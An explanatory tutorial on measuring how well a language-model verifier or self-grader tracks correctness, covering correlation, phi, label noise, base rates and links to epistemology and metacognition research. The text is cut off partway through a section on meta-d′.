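# Measuring whether a verifier tracks the truth by correlating its scores with correctness

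## Verifiers, self-evaluation and what truth tracking means

A verifier is a model or procedure that scores an answer without seeing the reference answer (the known correct one). Most of the recent interest in verifiers comes from work on large language models, which produce answers much faster than people can check them. A verifier's score can be a yes or no, or a number, for example between 0 and 1. When a model scores its own answer, the score is called a self-grade.

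These scores are of little use unless right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Testing this requires running the verifier on answers that people have already checked and comparing its scores with whether each answer was correct. Truth tracking, one measure of how well they match, is the correlation between score and correctness over a set of answers.

### Why models grade answers, their own included

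Grading is easy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, because its makers supply the correct answer to a factual question, tests for a program to pass, or a reference query to run against a database. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) points out that real tasks usually lack these. Someone who asks a model for a query over a new database doesn't already have the correct query. An expert could check the answer later, but the system often needs a grade immediately, so its developers use a model to grade the answer, either the one that wrote it or a related one.

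*LUMOS* (2026), a study of what language models know and how it shows in their output, prompts a model with a question and a proposed answer, sometimes with the reasoning behind the answer, and asks for a verdict of correct or incorrect. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) gets a graded score from a similar request, in which the model judges its own answer true or false. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so a program can read off the probabilities of "True" and "False", adding in the variants with a leading space or in capitals. An answer that the model would simply have called true might then score 0.83.

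Some researchers use the word "verifier" for a procedure that uses the correct answer to establish whether a prediction is right. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the verifiers include a check for an exact match with the correct string, a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, and a language model that receives the correct answer along with the predicted one and replies YES or NO. A verifier in the sense defined above has to estimate whether a prediction is right without being given the correct answer.

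The harm from a wrong grade depends on how the grade is used. If a model writes ten answers to one question and the user sees only the one with the highest grade, a wrong grade spoils one reply. Developers can also train the next version of the model on the answers that scored well, in which case it is trained to imitate any wrong answer that got a high grade.

Asadolahi and colleagues address a third use, the memory of an agent. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agent for their students as something that performs actions, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt how it acts. Some agents adapt without further training by storing past tasks, each with the response and a score. When a new task comes in, the agent looks up similar ones, uses them as precedents, and stores the new attempt with its own score. The model's internal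 parameters never change, so whatever the agent learns is in the store. If a model assigns the scores, a wrong answer with a high score can later be retrieved as an example of how to do the task properly. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that this makes memory more dangerous than one-off selection, because the mistake can shape later answers, which are then stored too.

ReasoningBank, another memory system, draws reasoning strategies from attempts that the agent itself has judged successful or failed. Asadolahi and colleagues accept the gains its developers reported. They argue that self-graded memory can help when answers that look right are right, and becomes risky when they aren't. Finding out which case applies to a particular grader requires some answers that somebody has marked.

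### Three numbers for each answer

Suppose a model answers six quiz questions and grades its own answers. A separate verifier scores the same answers, and then a person checks them against an encyclopedia.

| Question | Model's answer | Self-grade (G) | Verifier score (V) | Ground truth (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capital of Turkey | Istanbul | 1 | 1 | 0 |
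| Chemical symbol for tungsten | W | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Year of the first Moon landing by astronauts | 1968 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Painter of *Guernica* | Picasso | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Longest river in France | Rhône | 1 | 0 | 0 |

G is the self-grade, V is the verifier score, and U is the ground truth, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The six answers form a bank, which is the stored set of answers used to compute the correlation. Real banks are much larger.

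V and U are the letters that Asadolahi and colleagues use; they write r for the self-grade. In their scheme V is an audit of the self-grade, ideally from a different source of evidence, such as retrieved documents or what happens when a program runs. U has a restricted job. The researchers use it to measure how good the other two numbers are, and neither the agent nor the verifier ever sees it. (Their U can also take values in between, for answers that are partly useful, but 0 and 1 are enough for a quiz.)

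*LUMOS* lists the four possible outcomes of a yes/no verdict, and all four occur in the table. The verifier accepted two right answers (Canberra and Picasso) and one wrong one (Istanbul). It rejected one right answer (W) and two wrong ones (1968 and the Rhône). It made two mistakes in six, while the self-grader, which accepted everything, made three.

### Correlation, and the definition of truth tracking

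Correlation is a number between minus one and plus one that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Height and weight are positively correlated among adults because taller people tend to be heavier. A verifier's scores have a correlation of plus one with correctness if it gives every correct answer the same score and every wrong answer the same lower score. The correlation is minus one if those two scores are swapped, and zero if right and wrong answers get the same score on average.

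In the quiz, V's scores average 2/3 over the correct answers and 1/3 over the wrong ones, so the correlation is positive, at about +0.33. It is below +1 because V misjudges the Istanbul and tungsten answers.

The general level of the scores does not affect the correlation. A verifier that gave 0.7 to every correct answer and 0.6 to every wrong one would have a correlation of plus one, even though 0.6 seems high for a wrong answer.

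In column G, the self-grader gave 1 to all six answers, so its correlation with correctness is undefined because the calculation ends in zero divided by zero. A verifier that tossed a coin for each answer would have scores that vary, and over a large bank its correlation would probably be close to zero. A constant score is useless for telling one answer from another, but it doesn't prove that the grader lacks the ability to do so. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes a person who is quite capable of introspection but, out of shyness, rates every trial of an experiment as low confidence, so the ratings don't show that ability.

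With these pieces in place the definition is short:

**Truth tracking = Corr(V, U)**, the correlation between verifier score and ground truth over a bank of answers.

Asadolahi and colleagues use the phrase this way. They want a verifier to have a high Corr(V, U) and, as a separate requirement, to make errors that don't follow the self-grader's errors. They don't specify how high the correlation must be, and treat the criterion more as something to improve than as a fixed cutoff. They also apply the phrase to the scores already stored in an agent's memory, so we can measure how well a self-grade tracks the truth by replacing V with G.

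Researchers first compute Corr(V, U) on a validation bank, where the answers have been marked for correctness. They use the result to decide whether to trust the verifier on unmarked answers. This assumes that the new answers resemble the marked ones. A verifier that does well on capital cities may do badly on chemical symbols, so a value of Corr(V, U) describes a particular verifier on a particular bank. The correlation is also defined only over a set of answers, so being right about one answer, such as Canberra, doesn't show that a verifier tracks the truth.

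Other researchers have the same aim but use different names for it. *TruthTorchLM* (2025) presents a software library for predicting whether a model's output is true. The library labels answers as correct or incorrect, then measures how well high scores match correct answers and low scores match incorrect ones, using statistics other than correlation.

### Older uses of the idea

In his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, Robert Nozick used the idea of tracking the truth to explain what a true belief needs in order to count as knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint, gives four conditions for a person to know a proposition p: p is true; they believe p; if p were not true, they would not believe it; and if p were true, they would believe it. A true belief that meets the last two conditions tracks the truth. To show why the fourth is needed, Nozick describes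 a man floating in a tank. Operators stimulate the man's brain so that he believes he is floating in a tank. His belief is true, and he wouldn't hold it if he were outside the tank. But the operators could just as easily have given him the opposite belief, so he doesn't know where he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* reports that most epistemologists now reject the third condition as a requirement on knowledge. One problem is that it seems to imply that a man knows he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon.

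An observed correlation captures part of Nozick's idea of tracking the truth. He describes perfect sensitivity to the truth as "beliefs and facts varying together", and Corr(V, U) measures how far scores and facts varied together across a bank. But his conditions concern what would have happened to a single belief if the facts had been different, whereas a bank contains many different answers, each paired with the actual facts. Suppose a verifier accepts long answers and rejects short ones, and the correct answers in a bank happen to be exactly the long ones. The correlation is 1, but the verifier would still have accepted any of those long answers if it had been wrong. Only a bank that included some long wrong answers could reveal this.

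Sherrilyn Roush's version of Nozick's theory is closer to the data. She replaced his "if it were true" and "if it were false" with conditional probabilities: a high probability of believing p given that p is true, and a high probability of not believing it given that p is false. With a bank, we can measure something similar, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects, although these pool many propositions where Roush considers one. Arló-Costa (2006), reviewing Roush's *Tracking Truth*, thought the replacement was "a change of theme", because conditional probabilities obey a different logic from statements about what would have happened. If that is right, the same objection applies to Corr(V, U), which is also a statement about frequencies. It can be strong evidence that a verifier responds to correctness, but it doesn't establish what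 the verifier is responding to.

"Sensitivity" means different things in philosophy and statistics. Becker and Black explain in *The resilience of sensitivity* that Nozick used the word for both his third and fourth conditions, and that philosophers now mostly use it for the third, not believing p if p were false. In statistics, a yes/no verifier's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, which is closer to Nozick's fourth condition.

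Psychologists have long made this kind of measurement on people. In a typical experiment, a person answers a series of questions and says after each one how sure they are. The experimenter records 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then 1 for high confidence and 0 for low, and correlates the two lists. The correlation measures metacognition, here meaning how well people can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones. A person's confidence corresponds to G in the quiz, because the same person answers and grades, but the calculation is the same for V. Fleming and Lau trace the practice back to the early years of experimental psychology and warn that the coefficient also depends on how readily a person reports high confidence in general.

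## Collecting the answers, the scores and the correct labels

### Whose answers, and to which questions

The simplest way to make the bank resemble the verifier's later work is to take questions like those the system will receive, have the same model answer them, and keep every answer, including the hopeless ones. If the verifier will pick among several answers to one question, the bank also needs several answers per question.

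Relying on a result from someone else's bank avoids the expense of labelling, but it is risky because the result may not hold for a different set of answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two language models judged answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had given to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Fiedler described each judge by the share of correct answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted. This gap is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a gap of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The 95% interval for the lower figure ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been unable to tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. On mathematics questions, its gap was 0.52 for Qwen's answers and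 0.40 for Gemma's.

The mix of wrong answers also matters, because some are much easier to reject than others. Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, tested models that judge whether a description fits a video. In one task, an object sits under one of three cups, the cups change places, and the model scores a proposed list of the object's positions. Some wrong lists had the wrong starting cup, which is clear from the opening frame. Others had the correct start and end but errors in between. Across this task and a similar one with switches, six pairings of model and task met criteria the researchers had set beforehand. In those six, the correct list outscored the first kind of wrong list in 85 to 96% of comparisons and the second kind in 46 to 58%, where guessing would give 50%.

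A bank full of easy wrong answers would therefore make a verifier look better than it is. Weng and Huang examined 100 wrong answers that a real model had given about ordinary videos, and found that 73 got a detail wrong and only 3 denied that the event had happened. A bank filled with denials would test the verifier on a mistake the model rarely makes.

### The form of the score

A yes/no verdict is the easiest score to collect, but it doesn't distinguish a barely acceptable answer from an obviously correct one. A rating from 0 to 100 allows finer distinctions, but models may use only a small part of the scale. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked models how confident they were in their own answers. Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, but the ratings could be very unevenly spread.

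Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, recovers some of the detail lost in a single rating. Suppose a verifier rates two answers from 1 to 5. It gives the first answer an 80% probability of a 5, 15% of a 4 and 5% of a 3, and the second 55%, 35% and 10%. The most likely rating is 5 for both, so using only that rating would score them equally, but the weighted averages are 4.75 and 4.45.

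Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, tested this on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out in a computer's command line. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 200 attempts, and the researchers counted how often a successful attempt got a higher score than a failed one at the same task. They changed three things:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score tokens in the average, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
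| Repeated scorings of each attempt, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | about 77.5% |
| One criterion, then three criteria averaged | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The gains in pairwise accuracy are modest, and Kwok and colleagues don't report how much the correlation with correctness would change. They also note that averaging removes random variation between scorings, but even sixteen scorings won't correct a verifier that misjudges an attempt for the same reason every time.

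The effect on ties was much larger, which matters most when the verifier has to choose among answers. With a single scoring, an ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons, while the averaged scores never tied. But breaking a tie can still favor the wrong answer. On one pair of attempts at speeding up a database query, a judge using a 1–5 scale tied them in 88 of 100 runs. Averaging over the same scale removed all the ties and put the correct attempt ahead in 69 runs and the wrong one ahead in 31. With a 20-point scale, the correct attempt came out ahead in 77 runs.

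The prompt in this study shows the verifier two attempts side by side, so the score of one may depend on the other. It is better to score each answer in the bank alone, or at least to record what appeared next to it. Some commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so only the written rating is available unless a second, open model does the scoring.

The scores also depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Weng and Huang tested four models on pairs of videos, with the same two descriptions to choose from but a different correct one for each video. Three of the models got both videos in a pair right less than 10% of the time without written reasoning, but those three got both right 70 to 100% of the time with it. On ordinary footage, where a model first had to find the event and one option denied that it happened, reasoning lowered the accuracy of two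 of the four models by about 23 percentage points. It seems safest to treat the same model with and without written reasoning as two verifiers, each with its own correlation.

### Where the labels come from

Multiple-choice questions give the cleanest labels, because a program only has to compare the chosen option with the answer key. Free-text answers are often graded by a language model, and what counts as correct depends on the wording of its instructions. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), a paper on agent memory, includes a grading prompt with instructions to be "generous" and to accept an answer that touches on the same topic or time as the reference, so an answer with the right topic and a wrong detail could easily pass.

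*Verifiable Memory* (2026) instead uses a graded label from 0.0 to 1.0, with 0.6–0.7 for an answer that is partly right but lacks something important. Anyone who wants a yes/no label from these grades has to pick a cut-off, and should do so before looking at the verifier's scores. Labels from different procedures also don't compare well. Asadolahi and colleagues decline to rank models from different companies as self-graders because they established correctness differently across banks.

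For programs and agent tasks, the label usually comes from tests. Tests check only what their writers thought to check, and they sometimes require behaviour that the task did not specify. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks for OpenAI and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The organisers discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of those 500 had tests that accepted wrong patches.

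Zhang and colleagues needed reliable labels to test their system, which writes verifiers for agent tasks. So they audited the official checkers of six benchmarks by running solutions of known quality. Many of these solutions were near-misses, made by removing one step from a correct solution or changing one value.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Defects that the audit confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 accept a near-miss; on 24 more, doing nothing passes the database check |
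| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 give full marks to a reference patch with a piece missing |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 82 | 27 accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 66 | 6 accept a defective result |
| TB-Science (research tasks) | 70 | 3 accept a defective result |

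One checker for a survival analysis passed a solution whose survival times were random numbers, because the checker only searched the script for certain patterns. Some errors were too strict, but most were too lenient.

These are counts of flawed tasks, not the share of wrong labels in a bank. The researchers searched for weak spots, which an agent's ordinary failures may never touch. The Terminal-Bench figures are closer to an error rate. The official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered versions of correct results. The researchers checked those 44 by hand and judged that 34 still met every requirement and 10 did not. If the 89 rejected versions were all wrong, the tests accepted 10 of 99 wrong results, or about 10% (calculated from the published counts).

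Human judges are slower, but comparing their answers is a useful check. Weng and Huang had two people independently mark 1,200 statements against the videos, without seeing any model output. The two agreed on 98.2% of the statements, but for each kind of wrong statement, they both confirmed the intended labels on only 383 of 400 videos.

### What wrong labels do to the correlation

Suppose 3% of labels are wrong at random. A perfect verifier's scores would have a correlation of about 0.94 with the labels if half the answers were correct, but only about 0.77 if 5% were correct.

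If 50 of 1,000 answers are correct and each label has a 3% chance of being wrong, about 28 wrong answers will be labeled correct and one or two correct answers will be labeled wrong. About 77 answers will then be labeled correct, and more than a third of them will be wrong. The verifier correctly rejects these wrong answers, but each rejection counts against it.

For the general formula, let L be the recorded label, a the share of wrong answers with the label "correct", and m the share of correct answers with the label "wrong". As before, p is the true share of correct answers. The share that appears correct is

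p′ = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a

and the correlation that the researcher observes is

**Corr(V, L) = Corr(V, U) × (1 − a − m) × √[p(1 − p) / (p′(1 − p′))]**

The factor 1 − a − m accounts for how wrong labels weaken the link between score and correctness. The square root adjusts for the change in how much the labels vary. With a = m = 0.03, the product of the two factors is 0.94 for p = 0.5 and 0.77 for p = 0.05. The same factors apply to imperfect verifiers, so a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.56 in the first bank and 0.46 in the second.

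When correct answers are rare, lenient labels, which mark wrong answers as correct, cause most of the drop in the measured correlation. With p = 0.05, a perfect verifier has a measured correlation of 0.79 if the only errors are 3% of wrong answers passing as correct, and 0.98 if they are 3% of correct answers failing. If the tests pass 10% of wrong answers, as the Terminal-Bench counts suggest for altered results, the correlation drops to 0.56. In the bank of 1,000, a person could remove the lenient errors by rechecking only the 77 answers labelled correct, which would bring the perfect verifier back to 0.98.

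If rechecking everything isn't feasible, one can estimate a and m by rechecking random samples from both groups. Dividing the observed correlation by the two factors then gives a corrected value. The formula assumes that, among answers of the same true correctness, label errors are unrelated to the verifier's scores.

### Evidence that the verifier shares with the labels

That assumption fails when the verifier reads the sources the labels came from. Suppose an out-of-date encyclopedia leads the labeller to mark five of 50 correct answers as wrong and five of 50 wrong answers as correct. A verifier that looks everything up in the same encyclopedia will agree with all 100 labels and show a correlation of 1, but its correlation with the truth will be 0.8. Label errors that the verifier shares can therefore make it look better than it is, unlike random ones, which make it look worse.

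Even an entirely accurate encyclopedia may also give misleading results if the question writers took every question from it. The verifier will always find the relevant page for those questions, but it may not for the ones users ask later. Asadolahi and colleagues test a verifier that retrieves outside evidence, and anyone relying on its correlation should find out whether the reference answers came from the same documents it searches. The same concern arises when one language model supplies the labels and a closely related one acts as the verifier, or when a model was trained on a public benchmark's answers.

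Zhang and colleagues keep the program that generates verifiers separate from the program that holds the labels, so neither loads the other. This stops a verifier from reading the labels, but it can't remove an error that entered both the verifiers and the labels from a common source.

### Missing and unreadable verdicts

Some answers will have no score because the verifier may crash, run out of time, or produce text without a verdict. Dropping these answers is easy, but it tends to make the verifier look better than it is, since the missing answers are often the difficult ones.

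In one example, Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On Terminal-Bench, verifiers written with a coding tool called pi had a kappa of 0.67 on the solutions they judged, the highest of any tool. But they gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 solutions. When the researchers counted each missing verdict as a mistake, pi's kappa fell to 0.05.

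The choice affects the correlation in the same way. Suppose a verifier is right about 80 of 100 answers and gives no verdict on the other 20, with correct and wrong answers equally common in both groups. Its correlation is 1.00 if the researcher drops the missing verdicts, 0.82 if they count as rejections, and 0.60 if they count as mistakes, which is a worst case. For most purposes, it is sensible to treat a missing verdict as the real system would. A system that accepts only answers with a clear "yes" would reject these 20. Researchers should fix the rule in advance and report the number of missing verdicts beside the correlation.

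### What to record for each answer

Storage costs very little compared with labelling, so it is worth keeping more than the three numbers G, V and U:

- the question, with an identifier and its source
- the full answer, the model and version that wrote it, and the seed
- the self-grade G, if the model gave one
- the verifier's version and prompt, and whether it reasoned in writing before scoring
- the verifier's raw output as well as the score V, with every repeated scoring kept separately
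- for a score from token probabilities, the total probability on the permitted score tokens, because a low total can make a capable model look incapable
- any documents or program output that the verifier saw
- the label U, the reference answer or test behind it, and who or what applied it
- the result of any second check of the label
- the reason for a missing verdict, such as a crash, a timeout or an unreadable reply

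## Computing the correlation and reading its size

A spreadsheet can compute Corr(V, U) from two columns, the verifier's scores and the labels. The size of the correlation is harder to interpret because it depends on how well the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones, and also on what fraction of answers are correct and what fraction the verifier accepts.

Pearson's correlation, the usual kind, is the covariance of V and U divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the average of the product of V and U minus the product of their averages. It is positive if correct answers tend to get higher scores.

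### The formula for a yes/no verifier

When V and U are both 0 or 1, statisticians call Pearson's correlation the phi coefficient. Many machine-learning researchers call it the Matthews correlation coefficient. It depends on four shares:

- p, the base rate: the share of answers that are correct
- q, the acceptance share: the share of all answers that the verifier accepts
- s, the sensitivity: the share of correct answers that it accepts
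- f, the false acceptance rate: the share of wrong answers that it accepts

The product V × U is 1 only when the verifier accepts a correct answer, so its average is sp, and the covariance is sp − pq. The accepted answers consist of correct ones, a share sp of the bank, and wrong ones, a share f(1 − p). Replacing q with sp + f(1 − p) turns the covariance into p(1 − p)(s − f). The standard deviation of a 0/1 quantity with average p is √(p(1 − p)), and the same holds for q. Dividing by both gives

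**phi = (s − f) × √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q))**

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive the same formula in a different way. Fiedler used the difference s − f to describe judges. Phi always has the same sign as this difference but can be larger or smaller.

Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 answers, half of them correct:

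| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Rejected | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Here s = 450/500 = 0.9, f = 100/500 = 0.2, p = 0.5 and q = 0.55. Then s − f = 0.7, √(p(1 − p)) = 0.500 and √(q(1 − q)) ≈ 0.497, so phi is 0.7 × 0.500/0.497, or about 0.70.

Computing the correlation directly from the counts gives the same result. The numerator is the product of the two cells where the verifier is right minus the product of the two where it is wrong, 450 × 400 − 100 × 50 = 175,000. The denominator is the square root of the product of the four totals, √(550 × 450 × 500 × 500), which is about 248,700.

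If exactly half the answers are correct and the verifier accepts exactly half, phi is s − f. A phi of 0.2 means that the verifier accepts 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. A phi of 0.76 means that it accepts 88% of the correct answers and 12% of the wrong ones.

### The same verifier at another base rate

Now suppose only 50 of the 1,000 answers are correct and the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before. It accepts 45 of the 50 correct answers and 190 of the 950 wrong ones, so q is 0.235. Phi is 0.7 × 0.218/0.424, or about 0.36, roughly half its earlier value.

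| Share of answers that are correct | Phi for s = 0.9 and f = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.56 |
| 95% | 0.45 |

The drop reflects a real change in how likely an accepted answer is to be correct. In the balanced bank, 82% of accepted answers are correct, against 11% of rejected ones. In the bank with 5% correct answers, the figures are 19% and less than 1%. Chicco and colleagues show that the magnitude of phi is the square root of the product of two differences. One is s − f, which stays at 0.7 here. The other is the share of correct answers among accepted answers minus the share among rejected ones, which falls from 0.71 to 0.18.

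Comparing phi across banks with different base rates can therefore mislead. In *Mind your prevalence!*, Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) constructed an example in which a model classifies chemical compounds in two test sets, with base rates of 90% and 60%. The model recognised a smaller share of both the positives and the negatives in the second set, yet phi was higher.

Their remedy is to calculate the phi that the verifier would have if half the answers were correct:

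**balanced phi = (s − f) / √((s + f)(2 − s − f))**

This is 0.70 for the example verifier in both banks. It is useful for comparing verifiers across banks, but it doesn't measure how informative a verdict will be in use, which can be calculated by putting the expected base rate into the original formula. Both calculations assume that s and f stay the same, but they may not. The judge in Fiedler's study, for example, had very different gaps for two models' answers to the same kind of question.

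Chicco and colleagues point out that the base rate of a test set is often arbitrary, as when a medical study recruits a convenient number of healthy controls. A researcher who adds correct answers to balance a bank also sets its base rate arbitrarily. Reporting p, s, f and the number of answers alongside phi lets a reader rebuild the table and recalculate phi for another base rate.

### The ceiling on phi

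A yes/no verifier can reach a phi of 1 only if the share of answers it accepts equals the share that are correct. Suppose half the answers are correct and the verifier accepts 80%. Even if it accepts every correct answer, it must also accept 60% of the wrong ones to reach 80%. So s − f is at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and phi is at most 0.5.

In general, the best verifier that accepts too much has s = 1 and f = (q − p)/(1 − p). The best one that accepts too little has f = 0 and s = q/p. Putting these values into the formula for phi gives

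- if q is at least p: **highest phi = √[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]**
- if q is at most p: **highest phi = √[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]**

For the example verifier, the ceiling is 0.90 in the balanced bank and 0.41 in the bank with 5% correct answers. Its phi of 0.36 in the second bank is far below 1 but close to the highest value possible for a verifier that accepts 23.5% of those answers.

Dividing phi by its ceiling can give a nearly useless verifier a perfect score. Suppose a verifier accepts one of the 500 correct answers in the balanced bank and rejects the other 999 answers. Its phi and its ceiling are both about 0.03, so the division gives 1. The ceiling is more helpful for diagnosis. If it is low, the verifier is accepting far too many or too few answers, and a different cut-off may help.

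### Graded scores

For a graded score, let M₁ be the average score of the correct answers and M₀ the average score of the wrong ones. The average of V × U is pM₁, and the average of V is pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀, so the covariance is p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the point-biserial correlation:

**Corr(V, U) = (M₁ − M₀) / SD(V) × √(p(1 − p))**

SD(V) is the standard deviation over all the answers together, with n rather than n − 1 in the denominator. For a yes/no verifier, M₁ is s, M₀ is f and SD(V) is √(q(1 − q)), so the formula reduces to the one for phi.

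Two other coefficients use only the order of the scores. Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and applies Pearson's formula. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma compares every correct answer with every wrong one. It takes the number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, subtracts the number in which it scores lower, and divides by the number of pairs without a tie.

The difference matters because the same information can come in several forms. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, scored each answer by the average log-probability the model assigned to its tokens. Here the model is grading its own answers, but the calculation is the same as for a verifier. Someone else might use the average probability per token (the geometric mean) or the probability of the whole answer. If all the answers have the same length, the three scores rank them the same way.

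Suppose eight answers are each ten tokens long. The four correct ones have per-token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four wrong ones have 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The correct answers average 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.3, and the standard deviation of all eight is 0.274. Pearson's correlation is therefore 0.4/0.274 × 0.5, or 0.73.

| Form of the score | Pearson | Spearman | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
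| Probability per token | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Logarithm of that probability | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Pearson's correlation falls in the last row because the highest score, 0.35, is more than three times the next one, and most of the others are close to zero. Changing the units, such as from 0–1 to 0–100, does not affect it. Spearman's correlation and gamma stay the same under any monotone rescaling, meaning one that keeps the scores in the same order. Asadolahi and colleagues report that a monotone recalibration left the truth tracking of their agent's stored scores at 0.22. A rank correlation must stay the same under such a recalibration, as must any correlation on scores that take only two values, but Pearson's correlation on a graded score will usually change.

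Spearman's correlation still depends on the base rate. If a verifier gives no tied scores and ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, Spearman's correlation in a large bank is √(3p(1 − p)), which is 0.87 when half the answers are correct and 0.38 when 5% are. Pearson's correlation has the same values if the scores are evenly spread. Gamma is 1 at both base rates, and for the yes/no verifier with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2 it is 0.95 at every base rate.

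Gamma achieves this by ignoring ties, which can be a serious omission. The verifier that accepts one correct answer and rejects 999 others has a gamma of 1, because the few pairs that aren't tied are all in the right order. Language models often produce ties when they write down a rating. Cacioli cites an experiment in which more than 78% of ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers.

Pearson's correlation is a sensible default because it accounts for the distances between scores and reduces to phi for a yes/no verifier. Spearman's is a useful check when the scale is arbitrary, as with log-probabilities. Anyone who reports gamma should also report the share of tied pairs.

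### When the correlation is undefined

All three coefficients are undefined in the same cases:

- The verifier gives every answer the same score, as the self-grader in the quiz did.
- Every answer in the bank is correct, or every answer is wrong.
- The bank contains only one answer with both a score and a label.

A constant score is easy to miss in a working system. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a judge that decided whether a model's weights could be updated. Its users assumed it worked because it always returned a score. The researchers tested three judges, including this one, by varying an imbalance they were supposed to detect. In 9 of 37 configurations, the score was the same at all four levels of imbalance. All nine came from the smallest judge, which was the one in use. The researchers recommend removing the property that a judge is meant to measure and checking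 whether its score changes.

A bank's correlation may also be defined overall but undefined within any topic where the model got every question right. Chicco and colleagues note that phi can be extended to cover the undefined cases. For testing a verifier, though, writing "undefined" and giving the reason is clearer, because a reader could mistake a substituted zero for a measured lack of correlation.

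### What psychologists learned about phi

Psychologists had similar problems when they used phi to measure self-knowledge. In their experiments, s is the share of a person's right answers given with high confidence, and f is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. Phi also depends on the person's general readiness to report high confidence, which Fleming and Lau call metacognitive bias.

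Suppose a person's feeling of certainty follows a bell curve whose average is two standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and half the answers are right. If the person reports high confidence whenever the feeling is above the midpoint between the two averages, they report it for 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones, and phi is 0.68. A more cautious person with the same two curves might report high confidence only when the feeling is at least three standard deviations above the average for wrong answers. They would then report it for 16% of right answers and 0.1% of wrong ones, and their phi would be 0.29.

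The two people are equally good at telling right from wrong, but the cautious one's acceptance share is far below the base rate, which lowers the maximum phi they can reach. A verifier's phi can fall in the same way if a developer changes its instructions from "accept if probably correct" to "accept only if certain".

The psychologist Thomas Nelson recommended gamma in 1984, partly because it doesn't assume bell curves. But Fleming and Lau cite simulations by Masson and Rotello in which gamma also changed with the general level of confidence. In the example above, gamma rises from 0.93 to 0.99 as phi falls, so which person appears to have better self-knowledge depends on the coefficient used.

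Task performance also affects the size of phi. Someone guessing at random can't know which guesses were lucky, so their phi would be about zero even with perfect introspection. Sherman and Seth (2024), in *Knowing that you know that you know?*, list phi and gamma among the measures that task performance distorts.

Mixing easy and hard questions can also raise phi. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) describes a hypothetical experiment in which half the images are invisible and half are perfectly clear. A person gets 50% of the invisible ones right by guessing and 100% of the clear ones, and reports high confidence only for the clear ones. These percentages give a phi of 0.58, even though the person can't tell which guesses were right.

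Similarly, a verifier that recognises easy questions and accepts any answer to them may have a fairly high correlation over a mix of easy and hard questions, yet be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

### Meta-d′ and free-form answers

Psychologists developed a measure called meta-d′ to separate self-knowledge from task performance. It requires a task with two possible responses, such as saying which of two images has the higher contrast. The calculation has three steps:

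1. Measure performance on the task as d′, the distance in standard deviations between the internal signals that the two kinds of stimulus produce. This comes from the share of correct responses to one kind and the share of incorrect responses to the other.
2. Work out what d′ an ideal observer, whose confidence used all the available evidence, would need in order to produce the person's confidence ratings. This is meta-d′.
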